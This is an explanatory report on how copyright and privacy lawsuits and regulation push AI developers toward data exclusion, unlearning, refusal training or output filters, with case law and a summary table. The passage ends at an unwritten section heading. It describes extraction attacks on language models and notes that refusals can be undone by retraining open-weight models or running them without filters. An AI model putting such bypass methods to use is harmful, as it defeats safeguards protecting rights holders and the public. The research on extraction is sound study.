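# How legal pressure over training data changes what AI models are stopped from doing

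## How a model keeps its training text and where a behavior can be stopped

Developers build a large language model, a statistical model that produces text, by training it on a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. Some of that writing is copyrighted, some contains personal details, and some is banned outright by law. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing copyright, and privacy laws in Europe and several American states let people ask a company to delete their data. Developers respond by changing the training data, the model, or the product around it. A change made to meet a legal demand is a compliance measure.

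Suppose a publisher complains to the developer of a chat model that the model reproduces passages from 500 of the publisher's novels, each 100,000 words long, and demands that this stop. The publisher may want the passages to stop appearing on users' screens, or it may want the novels removed from the model altogether. An engineer would approach these two jobs quite differently, and anyone judging the result would need different tests for each.

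### From novels to weights

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fifty tokens of English are roughly 37 words, so the 500 novels, which total 50 million words, are about 68 million tokens. The model is a network of simple computing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. A large model has billions of weights.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the training program repeats one exercise an immense number of times. It feeds in a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the program adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual next token would have scored higher. After enough fairy tales, for example, "time" becomes the most likely token after "once upon a" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*). The finished model writes by picking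 a likely next token, adding it to the text so far, and repeating. The exercise does not distinguish between learning English and learning page 212 of a particular novel, since both make the next token easier to predict.

Pretraining produces a model that continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further, partly on people's judgments of its answers, until it replies to requests like a chatbot. Users reach this model through a product, whose software puts the developer's instructions (the system prompt) ahead of the user's message. The software may also screen that message and may check the reply before anyone reads it.

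Memorization means that a model's weights encode a piece of training data closely enough that the model could reproduce it. Extraction means getting the model to output that text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. Researchers usually measure memorization through extraction because a memorized novel isn't stored in the weights as a file they can read. The weights contain only connection strengths that make the novel's sentences likely.

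A model that has memorized an article is far more likely to produce it than a similar article that it never trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) treats this comparison as the basis of any valid claim of extraction. The comparison matters because a prompt can itself supply the text that it seems to draw out. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will repeat it whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Some people doubt that the text is in the model in any meaningful sense. After The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, the economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick infringes too, because if you measure it finely enough and translate the number into English, you can find today's lead article. Unlike a model that has memorized an article, though, a toothpick yields every article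 equally well, including articles that nobody has written, so all the information comes from the person doing the measuring.

Repetition is the best-studied cause of memorization. Each further copy of a passage pushes the weights in the same direction again. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models completed a passage word for word more often when the training data held more copies of it, and that larger models did so more than smaller ones. This was more than good guessing, because a model of similar size trained on other data completed about 6 percent of the same test passages, compared with 40 percent for the model that had trained on them.

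Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested this in a controlled experiment. They inserted book passages, biographies and other texts into a training collection between 0 and 256 times each, chosen at random, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The models memorized a text less strongly from the same number of copies when the whole collection was five times larger. In the smaller models, passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memorization at the end, while passages confined to the last quarter were memorized better than those spread throughout. Popular and obscure books, inserted equally often, were memorized almost equally well. So if the model reproduces the publisher's best seller more readily than the rest of its list, the likely reason is the number of copies and quotations on the web rather than fame as such. However,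 these models are small by commercial standards, and the 8-billion-weight ones memorized the popular books slightly better.

No model can hold everything it trains on. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, or about 29 billion bits for a model with 8 billion weights. One model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about a five-hundredth of a bit per token. The developer can't use that average to show the publisher that the model hasn't stored the 500 novels. At eight bits a character and six characters a word, including the space, the novels would take 2.4 billion bits, about a twelfth of the capacity. This comparison is rough because the capacity estimate comes from models with at most 1.5 billion weights, but the novels would still fit. *Extracting memorized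 pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) documents, for 200 books, that memorization varies by model and by book.

### Text that a model holds and never shows

Because a model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole passage is a product. For a passage of fifty tokens it is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

where each p is the probability of the correct next token given everything before it. If every p is 0.99, the passage comes out complete in about 60 of 100 tries. At 0.9 it comes out about once in 200 tries. At 0.5 it comes out about once in a quadrillion, and no user will ever see it. Yet 0.5 is still remarkably high. On unfamiliar prose a model might average 0.1 per token, which gives a product of 10⁻⁵⁰. The distance between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁵⁰ reflects information about that one passage, and the information is in the weights. For one large model, Cooper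 and colleagues could support claims of memorization for book passages with probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷. A failed extraction is therefore no evidence that the text is absent.

A longer prompt raises these odds. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33 percent of their test passages from one model after a lead-in of 50 tokens, and 65 percent after a lead-in of 450. Few people paste a page of a novel into a chatbot to get the next page. Chat training also lowers the odds. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) explains that it removes the user's direct way of having the model continue a text, and can also teach the model to decline. Neither effect deletes the memorized text, and the same study still extracted training data from ChatGPT.

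Verbatim copying can therefore seem very rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's expert found 24 cases in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and the plaintiffs' experts found similar or lower rates, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. But *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models occasionally reproduced very long existing text in reply to innocent prompts. People who set out to extract text get much more than ordinary users get by accident. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) extracted long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models.

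### Suppression and removal

Suppose a model's training data contains the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". When given the first four words, the model completes the sentence with the number, and the person it belongs to objects.

The developer could train the model to decline such requests, or use software to blank out the digits. This is called suppression, because the model stops showing the behavior but what produces it is still in the weights. The number is still the most likely continuation, and it would return if someone undid the training or ran the model without the software. The developer could instead delete every copy of the sentence from the training data and train a new model. Given the same four words, that model would produce an arbitrary number. This is called removal, because the information is no longer in the weights and the model would have to learn it again from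 new training.

Removing data from a model doesn't guarantee that the model will never output it. A model retrained without a particular phone number still has the general pattern of phone numbers, and once it has written "555", a random guess at the last four digits has a one in ten thousand chance of being right. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) base their argument in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* on this limit and a second one, which is that suppressing an output leaves the data in the model.

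### Four places to intervene

The earliest place to stop a behavior is the training data. Data exclusion means leaving material out before training starts. It is the cleanest form of removal because a developer can find a novel in a dataset and delete it, but nobody can do that with weights. The trained weights then contain nothing from the deleted files, though they may well contain material from other sources, such as pirated copies under other file names, long quotations in reviews, and plot summaries. Bogen and colleagues give the case of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs of the character. Data exclusion also does nothing for a model already in service, so the developer would have to train a replacement, at great expense,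 to remove the publisher's 500 novels. A milder step is to keep one copy of each text and delete the duplicates. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites a tenfold difference in memorized output between models trained with and without duplicates.

The developer can instead try unlearning, which means changing the existing model's weights so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. If the model no longer recites the novels, the edit may have destroyed the information or only blocked the usual way of retrieving it, and the model would look the same in both cases. Bogen and colleagues class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression. They also warn that unlearning can damage neighboring material, because the weights that encode a novel also encode other things.

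A behavior can also be stopped later, through refusal training. This is further training that teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as a request to recite a chapter. It also changes the weights, but it targets the model's responses and leaves the stored text largely in place. Cooper points out that additional training can make models output memorized text that chat training had kept from appearing, which would make no sense if chat training had erased the text.

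The last place to stop a behavior is the output. An output filter is software outside the model that checks its text and blocks or rewrites some of it, leaving the weights unchanged. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a filter to block the regurgitation of protected books and news articles, and that in March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million output logs from before the filter. The plaintiffs probably wanted those logs because later ones record the model and the filter together. To recognize the 500 novels, a filter needs the novels or something derived from them, so the developer has to keep material the publisher wants gone. The filter is also separate from the weights. With an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain, each user decides whether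 to run a filter.

### What the law needs and what safety needs

For some legal demands, the choice between suppression and removal hardly matters. A publisher that objects to people reading chapters in a chatbot instead of buying the book loses no sales to a passage that readers can't obtain. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer Google Books as a rough analogy. Google holds scans of whole books but shows only snippets, and it permanently withholds one page in ten. The withheld pages remain in its database, and an American court accepted the arrangement as fair use. Europe's top court took a similar approach to privacy in 2019, when it required Google to hide certain search results but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

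Other demands concern the training data or the model itself rather than its outputs. A person who never agreed to the use of their data may want it removed from the training set even if the model never repeats it. A court that regards the model as a copy of the novels might order it destroyed, however good the output filter is. German and British courts have disagreed on whether a model contains such a copy, and American courts had not yet faced the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote.

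AI safety researchers intervene in the same four places to keep models from helping people build weapons. The material that concerns them is harder to identify than a novel, which has an exact text and an owner who can supply a list of titles. Knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule has neither, and Bogen and colleagues observe that a model may assemble it from an ordinary chemistry course. There may therefore be no obvious file to exclude and no fixed wording to filter. Suppression is also less reassuring here, because a reader who wants a novel can buy it, while someone who wants a weapon has reason to retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing.

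Legal pressure also falls unevenly. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* shows Google's and OpenAI's products drawing close copies of the Mona Lisa, presumably because the painting is in the public domain and nobody can sue over it. The essay predicts "swiss cheese" models, with holes wherever memorized material has provoked litigation. Rights holders choose what to sue over, and they have no particular reason to choose the material a safety researcher would. Developers who respond to their demands might end up with better tools for suppressing both memorized text and unsafe behavior, or with a model that won't recite a novel but is otherwise no safer.

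## What the law asks developers to prevent

A developer can break the law when it acquires a text, trains a model on it, or holds or distributes the model's weights, and when the model generates output. Most legal rules concern only one or two of these acts, and a developer that wants to comply cheaply will change only those. For example, a rule against pirating books gives a developer no reason to build an output filter. The publisher of the 500 novels can therefore obtain different things depending on which claim it brings and in which country.

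### Acquiring and training in American copyright law

Training a model on a novel involves copying it, and copyright gives the owner the exclusive right to make copies. American cases therefore mostly depend on fair use, a defense that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. A use that serves a new purpose, which judges call transformative, is much more likely to qualify as fair use.

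In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued the company that makes the chatbot Claude. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books, kept them in a permanent library, and trained models on some of them. It also bought and scanned print books. Judge William Alsup treated acquiring books and training on them separately, holding that training on the books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones was not.

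The authors argued that each finished model retained compressed copies of their books and could have recited them. Alsup assumed this was true and still found fair use. Anthropic's software filtered both users' prompts and the model's replies, and the authors didn't allege that any infringing text had reached users. Alsup compared this to Google's limits on how much of a scanned book a searcher can see. If infringing text had reached users, he wrote, the authors would have "a different case." In the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the lack of infringing outputs favors Anthropic on three of the four fair use factors.

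Under this ruling, a developer that had bought the 500 novels could leave them in the weights and use a good filter to suppress them in the model's output. But neither side asked Alsup to decide whether a developer may lawfully keep the copies that its filter needs.

A filter could not have made the pirated library fair use. All four fair-use factors weighed against it, even where Anthropic had later paid for the same books. Anthropic settled this part of the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and a judge has given the deal final approval, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not the models it had trained. On the same terms, the publisher would receive about $1.5 million, and its novels would remain in the model's weights.

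Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in Kadrey v. Meta, where thirteen authors had sued over Meta's Llama models. Llama is an open-weight model, so a filter like Anthropic's would have done little for Meta, and what the model itself would produce mattered more. Even with prompts designed for extraction, testers got no more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. Chhabria thought this was too little to matter. Memorization varies so much from book to book that the finding is weak evidence about other authors' books.

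Chhabria was more receptive to a theory called market dilution, under which a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing books that copy none of their sentences. Meta won on this point because the authors had brought almost no evidence. Alsup had rejected the theory outright. If other courts accept it, developers will face a complaint that no compliance measure in this field really addresses. A filter can't detect a competing novel that copies nothing, and a model that never saw the publisher's 500 novels would still have learned to write fiction from other novels. The developer would have to buy licenses or contest the evidence of harm.

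In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had built a search engine for legal research. Ross's contractor had written about 25,000 training memos using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for the Westlaw database. The search engine never showed users the headnotes, only passages from judicial opinions, which are free of copyright. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called this "an ordinary copyright case" and held that the use was unfair, because Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose highly similar to Westlaw's and hoped to compete directly with it. An output filter would have had nothing to block, so Ross could have avoided liability only by leaving the headnotes out of its training data or getting a license.

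The ruling's reach is disputed. Montgomery-Reeves pointed out that Ross's AI was not generative because it created no new expression. Copyright lawyers nevertheless expect litigants to test her reasoning almost immediately in pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026) gives the rights holders' reading in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection where an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Newspapers probably gain more from the ruling than publishers of novels do. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news competes with a newspaper roughly as Ross competed with Westlaw, but few people use a chatbot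 in place of a particular novel.

The largest test is the group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. Both sides have argued over summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for that ruling in early November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The Justice Department has told the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, as Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports. The news organizations answer that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. OpenAI also relies on evidence that verbatim copies rarely turned up in its logs. That evidence would help much more if the judge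 follows Alsup in caring about outputs than if the judge follows the Third Circuit.

### Guardrails as a defense and as evidence

In Concord v. Anthropic, the plaintiffs did get Claude to reproduce their lyrics. Universal, Concord, ABKCO and other music publishers sued in 2023 over the lyrics of about 500 songs. They asked for a preliminary injunction (an order that applies while a case is going on) requiring Anthropic to stop training on the lyrics and to keep the guardrails it had adopted against reproducing them. Anthropic said the guardrails made it unlikely that any user could obtain a substantial part of a lyric. The publishers called the guardrails "far from perfect" but wanted to make sure they stayed in place.

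The publishers and Anthropic settled the request about guardrails, and Judge Eumi Lee made their agreement an order on January 2, 2025. Anthropic must keep the guardrails on its existing models and apply them consistently to new ones, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). It may change them as long as they don't become materially less effective. If lyrics still get through, the publishers can start a dispute process. The agreement amounts to a legal duty to suppress lyrics in the models' output, but it doesn't require Anthropic to remove any lyrics from its training data or weights.

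Anthropic argued that lyrics appear all over the internet and that keeping current and future ones out of its training data would be complicated, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. In March 2025, Lee denied the publishers a preliminary injunction over training because they had not shown irreparable harm. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2025) notes that the ruling did not reach the merits.

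The publishers then tried to use the guardrails against Anthropic. One claim was contributory infringement, which makes a company liable for its users' infringement if it knows of the infringement and induces or materially contributes to it. Lee dismissed this claim in March 2025. The publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask for lyrics, and they seemed to accept that their own side had written at least some of the example prompts. Their amended complaint was more specific, counting more than 170,000 prompt and output records containing the word "lyric" over nine days, according to Complete Music Update's *Guardrails aren’t proof of infringement says Anthropic* (2025).

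Lee let the amended claim proceed in October 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) relies only on the allegations about guardrails. The publishers alleged that Anthropic adopted guardrails when it detected specific infringing outputs, and collected prompts and replies containing lyrics to improve the guardrails. They also alleged that Anthropic learned of a user's request each time a guardrail triggered, and had studied cases in which the guardrails failed. From these allegations, Lee inferred that Anthropic had actual knowledge of specific infringements by Claude's users.

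Anthropic had argued that safeguards "designed specifically to prevent infringement" can't be the basis for finding that it knew of infringement, and that knowing in general that Claude might reproduce lyrics isn't enough to make it liable. It also told the court that the allegations about its guardrails were "not true." Lee could not consider that denial, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim must assume the factual allegations are true, but she noted that Anthropic could raise it later.

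The publishers dropped the contributory claim in April 2026, along with a related claim that Anthropic profited from infringement it could have stopped. Anthropic says they did so the night before it filed its own brief, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). So nobody has established that Anthropic's guardrails gave it the knowledge the publishers alleged. The October ruling establishes only that a plaintiff who makes these allegations in enough detail can survive a motion to dismiss and gain access to the developer's records.

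Even that could influence how developers build filters. The damaging allegations concerned what Anthropic learned from running its guardrails, so a cautious lawyer might advise keeping fewer logs. But a developer with fewer logs has less evidence of whether its filter works. Removing the filter would be worse, since it was a large part of why Anthropic won on training in Bartz.

The publishers have since also used the guardrails to argue that Anthropic infringes directly. Direct infringement requires some voluntary act by the defendant, which lawyers call volition. Anthropic argues that the person who types the prompt makes the copy, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs. The publishers answer that the guardrails show Anthropic controls what Claude outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*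 (2026). This argument does not depend on what Anthropic knew about any particular user, so keeping fewer logs would be no defense.

The parties also disagree about when Anthropic added copyright guardrails. The publishers say it did so only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic says it has long used guardrails and later strengthened them. The date matters because the publishers want to distinguish their case from Bartz and Kadrey, in which the plaintiffs showed no infringing output. The publishers also argue market dilution, saying that AI-written lyrics are crowding streaming services. Anthropic replies that Universal told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication" that such dilution was a material issue.

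Lee heard the summary judgment motions on October 21, 2026, and had not ruled a few days later. She appeared open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics could be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another hearing, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. If she treats verbatim lyrics, distorted lyrics and new lyrics separately, a filter that matches exact text will deal with only the verbatim lyrics.

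In a second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive but let the publishers amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The publishers allege that Anthropic obtained works by torrenting, a form of file sharing. Anthropic had asked the court to dismiss only the claims about outputs and copyright notices, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). After Bartz, claims about how a company acquired its data are probably the hardest to get dismissed early.

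The claim about copyright notices concerns how a developer prepares its data. American law forbids people to remove the author's name, the title or the copyright notice from a work if they have reason to know that this will conceal infringement. Developers routinely remove such material when they clean up web pages. The publishers allege that Anthropic compared two tools for doing this and chose the one that removed copyright notices more thoroughly. Lee found it plausible that Anthropic had reason to know this would conceal its own infringement, because its founders understood that models memorize text and would reproduce the notices too if they were left in. Keeping the notices would answer the claim, but it would not keep lyrics out of the model. The claim may be weakening. In September 2026 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal of similar claims about an AI coding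 model in Doe v. GitHub, and Anthropic cited the decision to Lee the next day, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

### Whether the weights are themselves a copy

If a model's weights count as a copy of a novel, the developer may infringe copyright just by keeping the model on its servers, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model makes another copy. An output filter would not prevent either kind of copying. Alsup avoided the question of whether weights are copies by assuming that the models contained copies and finding fair use anyway. European courts have had to address it more directly because European copyright law has no general fair use defense.

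The Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that a model's weights can be a copy of a work it was trained on. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, largely intact, in reply to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store patterns learned from all of their training data rather than particular texts, and that users are responsible for the outputs they prompt. The court held that the lyrics were in the weights, that storing them as probabilities still counted as copying, and that OpenAI was responsible for the outputs.

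OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis. The judges accepted that the exception can cover copies made while assembling a training set. They held that it doesn't cover a model that retains the lyrics, because retaining them goes beyond analysis and interferes with the songwriters' ability to exploit their work. Under this reasoning, a developer could lawfully train on a novel but break the law if the model memorizes it. The judgment was not final when issued. GEMA has brought a second case in Munich against Suno, whose system generates songs, and the court heard it in January 2026. That case raises similar questions about music, where a listener may recognize a melody even though no two recordings match exactly.

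The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion a week before the OpenAI judgment. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them, which in effect gave Getty what it could have won. Getty still claimed that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, like a set of weights, could be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it had never stored or reproduced Getty's pictures, and she allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

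The two courts disagree less than the results suggest. The Munich case concerned lyrics that the model could reproduce, while the London case concerned an image model that, on the evidence, did not store its training images. A model can memorize some works and not others, so both courts could be right about the works before them. They do differ in emphasis, since the London judge asked whether the model stores the work, while the Munich judges were willing to infer storage from its output.

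American law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with a machine. A compressed music file easily fits this definition, although it contains only numbers. Lemley and Cooper propose a functional test for models that gives more weight to whether people can get the work out in practice than to how the model encodes it. If a model reproduces a memorized passage in full in most attempts, it seems natural to call the model a copy of that passage. If this happens once in a quadrillion attempts, nobody can use the model to read the passage, even though the information is still in the weights.

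The difficulty is deciding whether to test the finished product or the model's weights alone. A publisher's experts might be able to extract a chapter from the weights even though the product refuses users who ask for it. A court that tests the product would count those refusals in the developer's favor. If it tests the weights instead, the developer would need either an unlearning method that prevents extraction or a new model. For an open-weight model, only the weights are worth testing, since anyone can run them without the safeguards.

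A finding that weights are a copy also opens the way to the most drastic remedy, because American copyright law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to make them. The New York Times, in its complaint against OpenAI, asked for the destruction of models and training sets that contain its work. A loose precedent outside copyright is a 2021 order by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, requiring the photo app Everalbum to delete algorithms it had developed from its users' photographs. Destroying a general-purpose language model would cost far more, and the 500 novels make up only about one part in 220,000 of a 15-trillion-token training set. Judges have discretion over this remedy and would probably ask first whether a filter, unlearning or a payment would protect the publisher well enough.

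### Whether a later fix can cure unlawful training

Suppose the developer trained on pirated copies of the novels, then received the publisher's demand, installed a filter, and unlearned the novels so well that no test can detect them. Rights holders can argue that the developer infringed when it copied the novels, and that nothing done to the weights afterwards undoes that. Bartz supports this argument on acquisition, because Anthropic's later purchases did not excuse its pirated library. Ross supports it on training, because the search engine never displayed the headnotes.

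An American court can award damages of between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The 500 novels could cost the developer between $375,000 and $75 million. Even a perfect filter wouldn't reduce the number of works infringed, though a court might consider the developer's conduct when choosing an amount within the range.

Developers reply that copyright protects authors against substitutes for their books, and that copies nobody reads are not substitutes. They argue that the internal copies are a step toward a lawful product, as they were for Google Books, and that the legal question is whether protected text reaches the public. Alsup's treatment of training supports this argument, as does the Getty case, where Getty dropped its claim about outputs once the prompts that had produced them no longer worked.

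Both sides are right about different claims. A filter is irrelevant to a claim that the developer obtained the text wrongfully or used it to build a direct competitor. If the claim depends on what users receive, a filter that was running when the product launched may mean that no infringement occurred. A filter added after a complaint helps less. It can make an injunction unnecessary and keep damages from growing, but it doesn't excuse earlier outputs, which is why the date of Anthropic's guardrails is in dispute. Unlearning after a complaint has the same limits, but if it works, it also answers a claim that the weights are a copy.

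### Privacy: erasure, correction and anonymous models

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, applies whenever an organization processes information about an identifiable person. People can have their data erased on several grounds, for instance if the organization processed it unlawfully or no longer needs it. They can also have inaccurate data corrected. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. If a model has memorized someone's phone number and that person asks for erasure, the developer can delete the number from its stored training files. It is harder to determine whether the model's weights also contain personal data. If they do, the right to erasure applies to the model too.

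In a July 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that language models don't contain personal data. It said a model stores fragments of words and the relations between them, which lack the link to a particular individual that makes information personal. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people can direct their requests only at the system's inputs and outputs. An output filter that reliably withholds a person's phone number would therefore satisfy that person's request to remove it. The authority added that unlawful training doesn't by itself make it unlawful to use the resulting model.

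The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected such a general answer in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. According to the Board, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through ordinary queries, whether on purpose or not. Regulators have to decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

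This resembles Lemley and Cooper's functional test because it depends on what people can get out of the model, regardless of how the model encodes it. It is still demanding. A number that the model outputs once in a million attempts may look safe in a chat product with rate limits, but much less so in an open-weight model that someone can query all day on their own computer. The developer must also keep records of its tests so it can show its regulator how it reached its conclusion.

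The Board also considered what follows if the training was unlawful. If the developer keeps using a model that contains personal data, regulators have to judge how far the unlawful training affects that use. If the developer first makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the unlawful training doesn't affect later use. Anonymizing the model comes closer to a cure than anything in the copyright cases, although regulators can still penalize the training. They can, for example, order the developer to erase the data it processed unlawfully or, where that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself.

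California has moved in a similar direction to the Board. Since 2025, its privacy statute has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

A right to correction is harder to satisfy than a right to erasure. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking other information about the person too. OpenAI had no stored date to edit, because the model had generated the date rather than looking it up. Some developers have blocked people's names altogether, which prevents true statements about them as well as false ones. This fits poorly with a right to accurate information, but a regulator may accept it if the person would rather the model produced nothing about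 them.

### Rules that prescribe safeguards, and outright bans

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can show that they meet this requirement. Developers that sign its copyright chapter promise not to bypass paywalls and similar barriers when they collect text from the web, to exclude websites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent large-scale infringers, and to respect machine-readable notices by which owners reserve their rights. Those notices have legal force in the EU because the copyright exception for commercial text and data mining doesn't apply to works whose owners have opted out.

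The signatories also promise proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training material, terms of use that forbid infringement, and a contact point for complaints. The chapter combines data exclusion with suppression, but does not require unlearning or any test of what remains in the weights. A publisher can expect the copies on its website to be excluded if it posted the right notices before the developer collected the data, but if it complains after training, it can expect little more than an output filter. Pirated copies on sites that no authority has identified may still enter the training data.

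No license, purpose or fair use argument makes sexual images of children lawful. Possessing them is a crime in the United States and most other countries, so the law covers both training files and outputs. Developers have to exclude the illegal files, but a model trained only on lawful images can still generate illegal ones, much as CommonCanvas can draw Mickey Mouse without having trained on a Disney film. Developers therefore also need to block requests for such images and check what the model produces. A bill the British government introduced in 2025 went further, proposing a new offense of possessing, making or supplying an image generator optimized to make such images.

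These bans also complicate testing. The obvious way to test whether a model will reproduce a novel is to try to extract the text, but a developer that tries to make its model generate abuse images risks committing the crime it wants to prevent. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorized testers run such tests.

"Nudification" means using AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude or sexual image without their consent. In December 2026, the European Commission announced that an EU ban on apps for this purpose had begun to apply that month. The ban targets what a product does. Training data has little bearing on it because the user supplies the victim's photograph, so excluding data would help only if the developer left out nude images in general. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images and requires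 online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It regulates the people who post the images and the platforms that carry them, but not the model.

The table gives the cheapest measure that would probably satisfy each demand. Several entries depend on rulings that courts may still overturn.

| Demand | Act it targets | Cheapest measure that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop building a library of pirated books (Bartz) | Acquiring | Obtain lawful copies; for past downloads, pay and delete the files |
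| Don't let training lead to copies for the public (Bartz, Kadrey) | Training, judged largely by outputs | An output filter from launch, or a model that yields only short fragments |
| Don't train a direct competitor on protected material (Ross) | Training | Data exclusion or a license |
| Don't flood the market with competing works (dilution theory) | Training and output | None of the technical measures; a license |
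| Keep lyrics away from users (agreed order in Concord) | Output | Guardrails, carried over to each new model |
| Don't strip copyright notices to conceal infringement | Preparing data | Leave the notices in the training text |
| Don't hold memorized lyrics (GEMA v. OpenAI) | Holding weights, and output | Unlearning that prevents extraction, or a new model without the lyrics; a filter covers only the outputs |
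| Don't import a model that is an infringing copy (Getty) | Holding weights | Nothing, if the model stores no copies |
| Erase personal data, on Hamburg's view | Stored data and output | Delete it from stored files and filter the output |
| Erase personal data, on the European Data Protection Board's view | Stored data, weights and output | Delete it from stored files and make extraction from the model insignificantly likely |
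| Correct personal data | Output, and perhaps weights | Block the false statement, if the regulator accepts silence as correction |
| Follow the EU code's copyright chapter | Acquiring and output | Respect opt-outs, skip listed piracy sites, and add output safeguards |
| Keep out sexual images of children | Acquiring, training and output | Data exclusion together with refusals and output filters |
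| Don't offer nudification | Output | Remove the function or reliably block it |

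## Leaving material out of the training data

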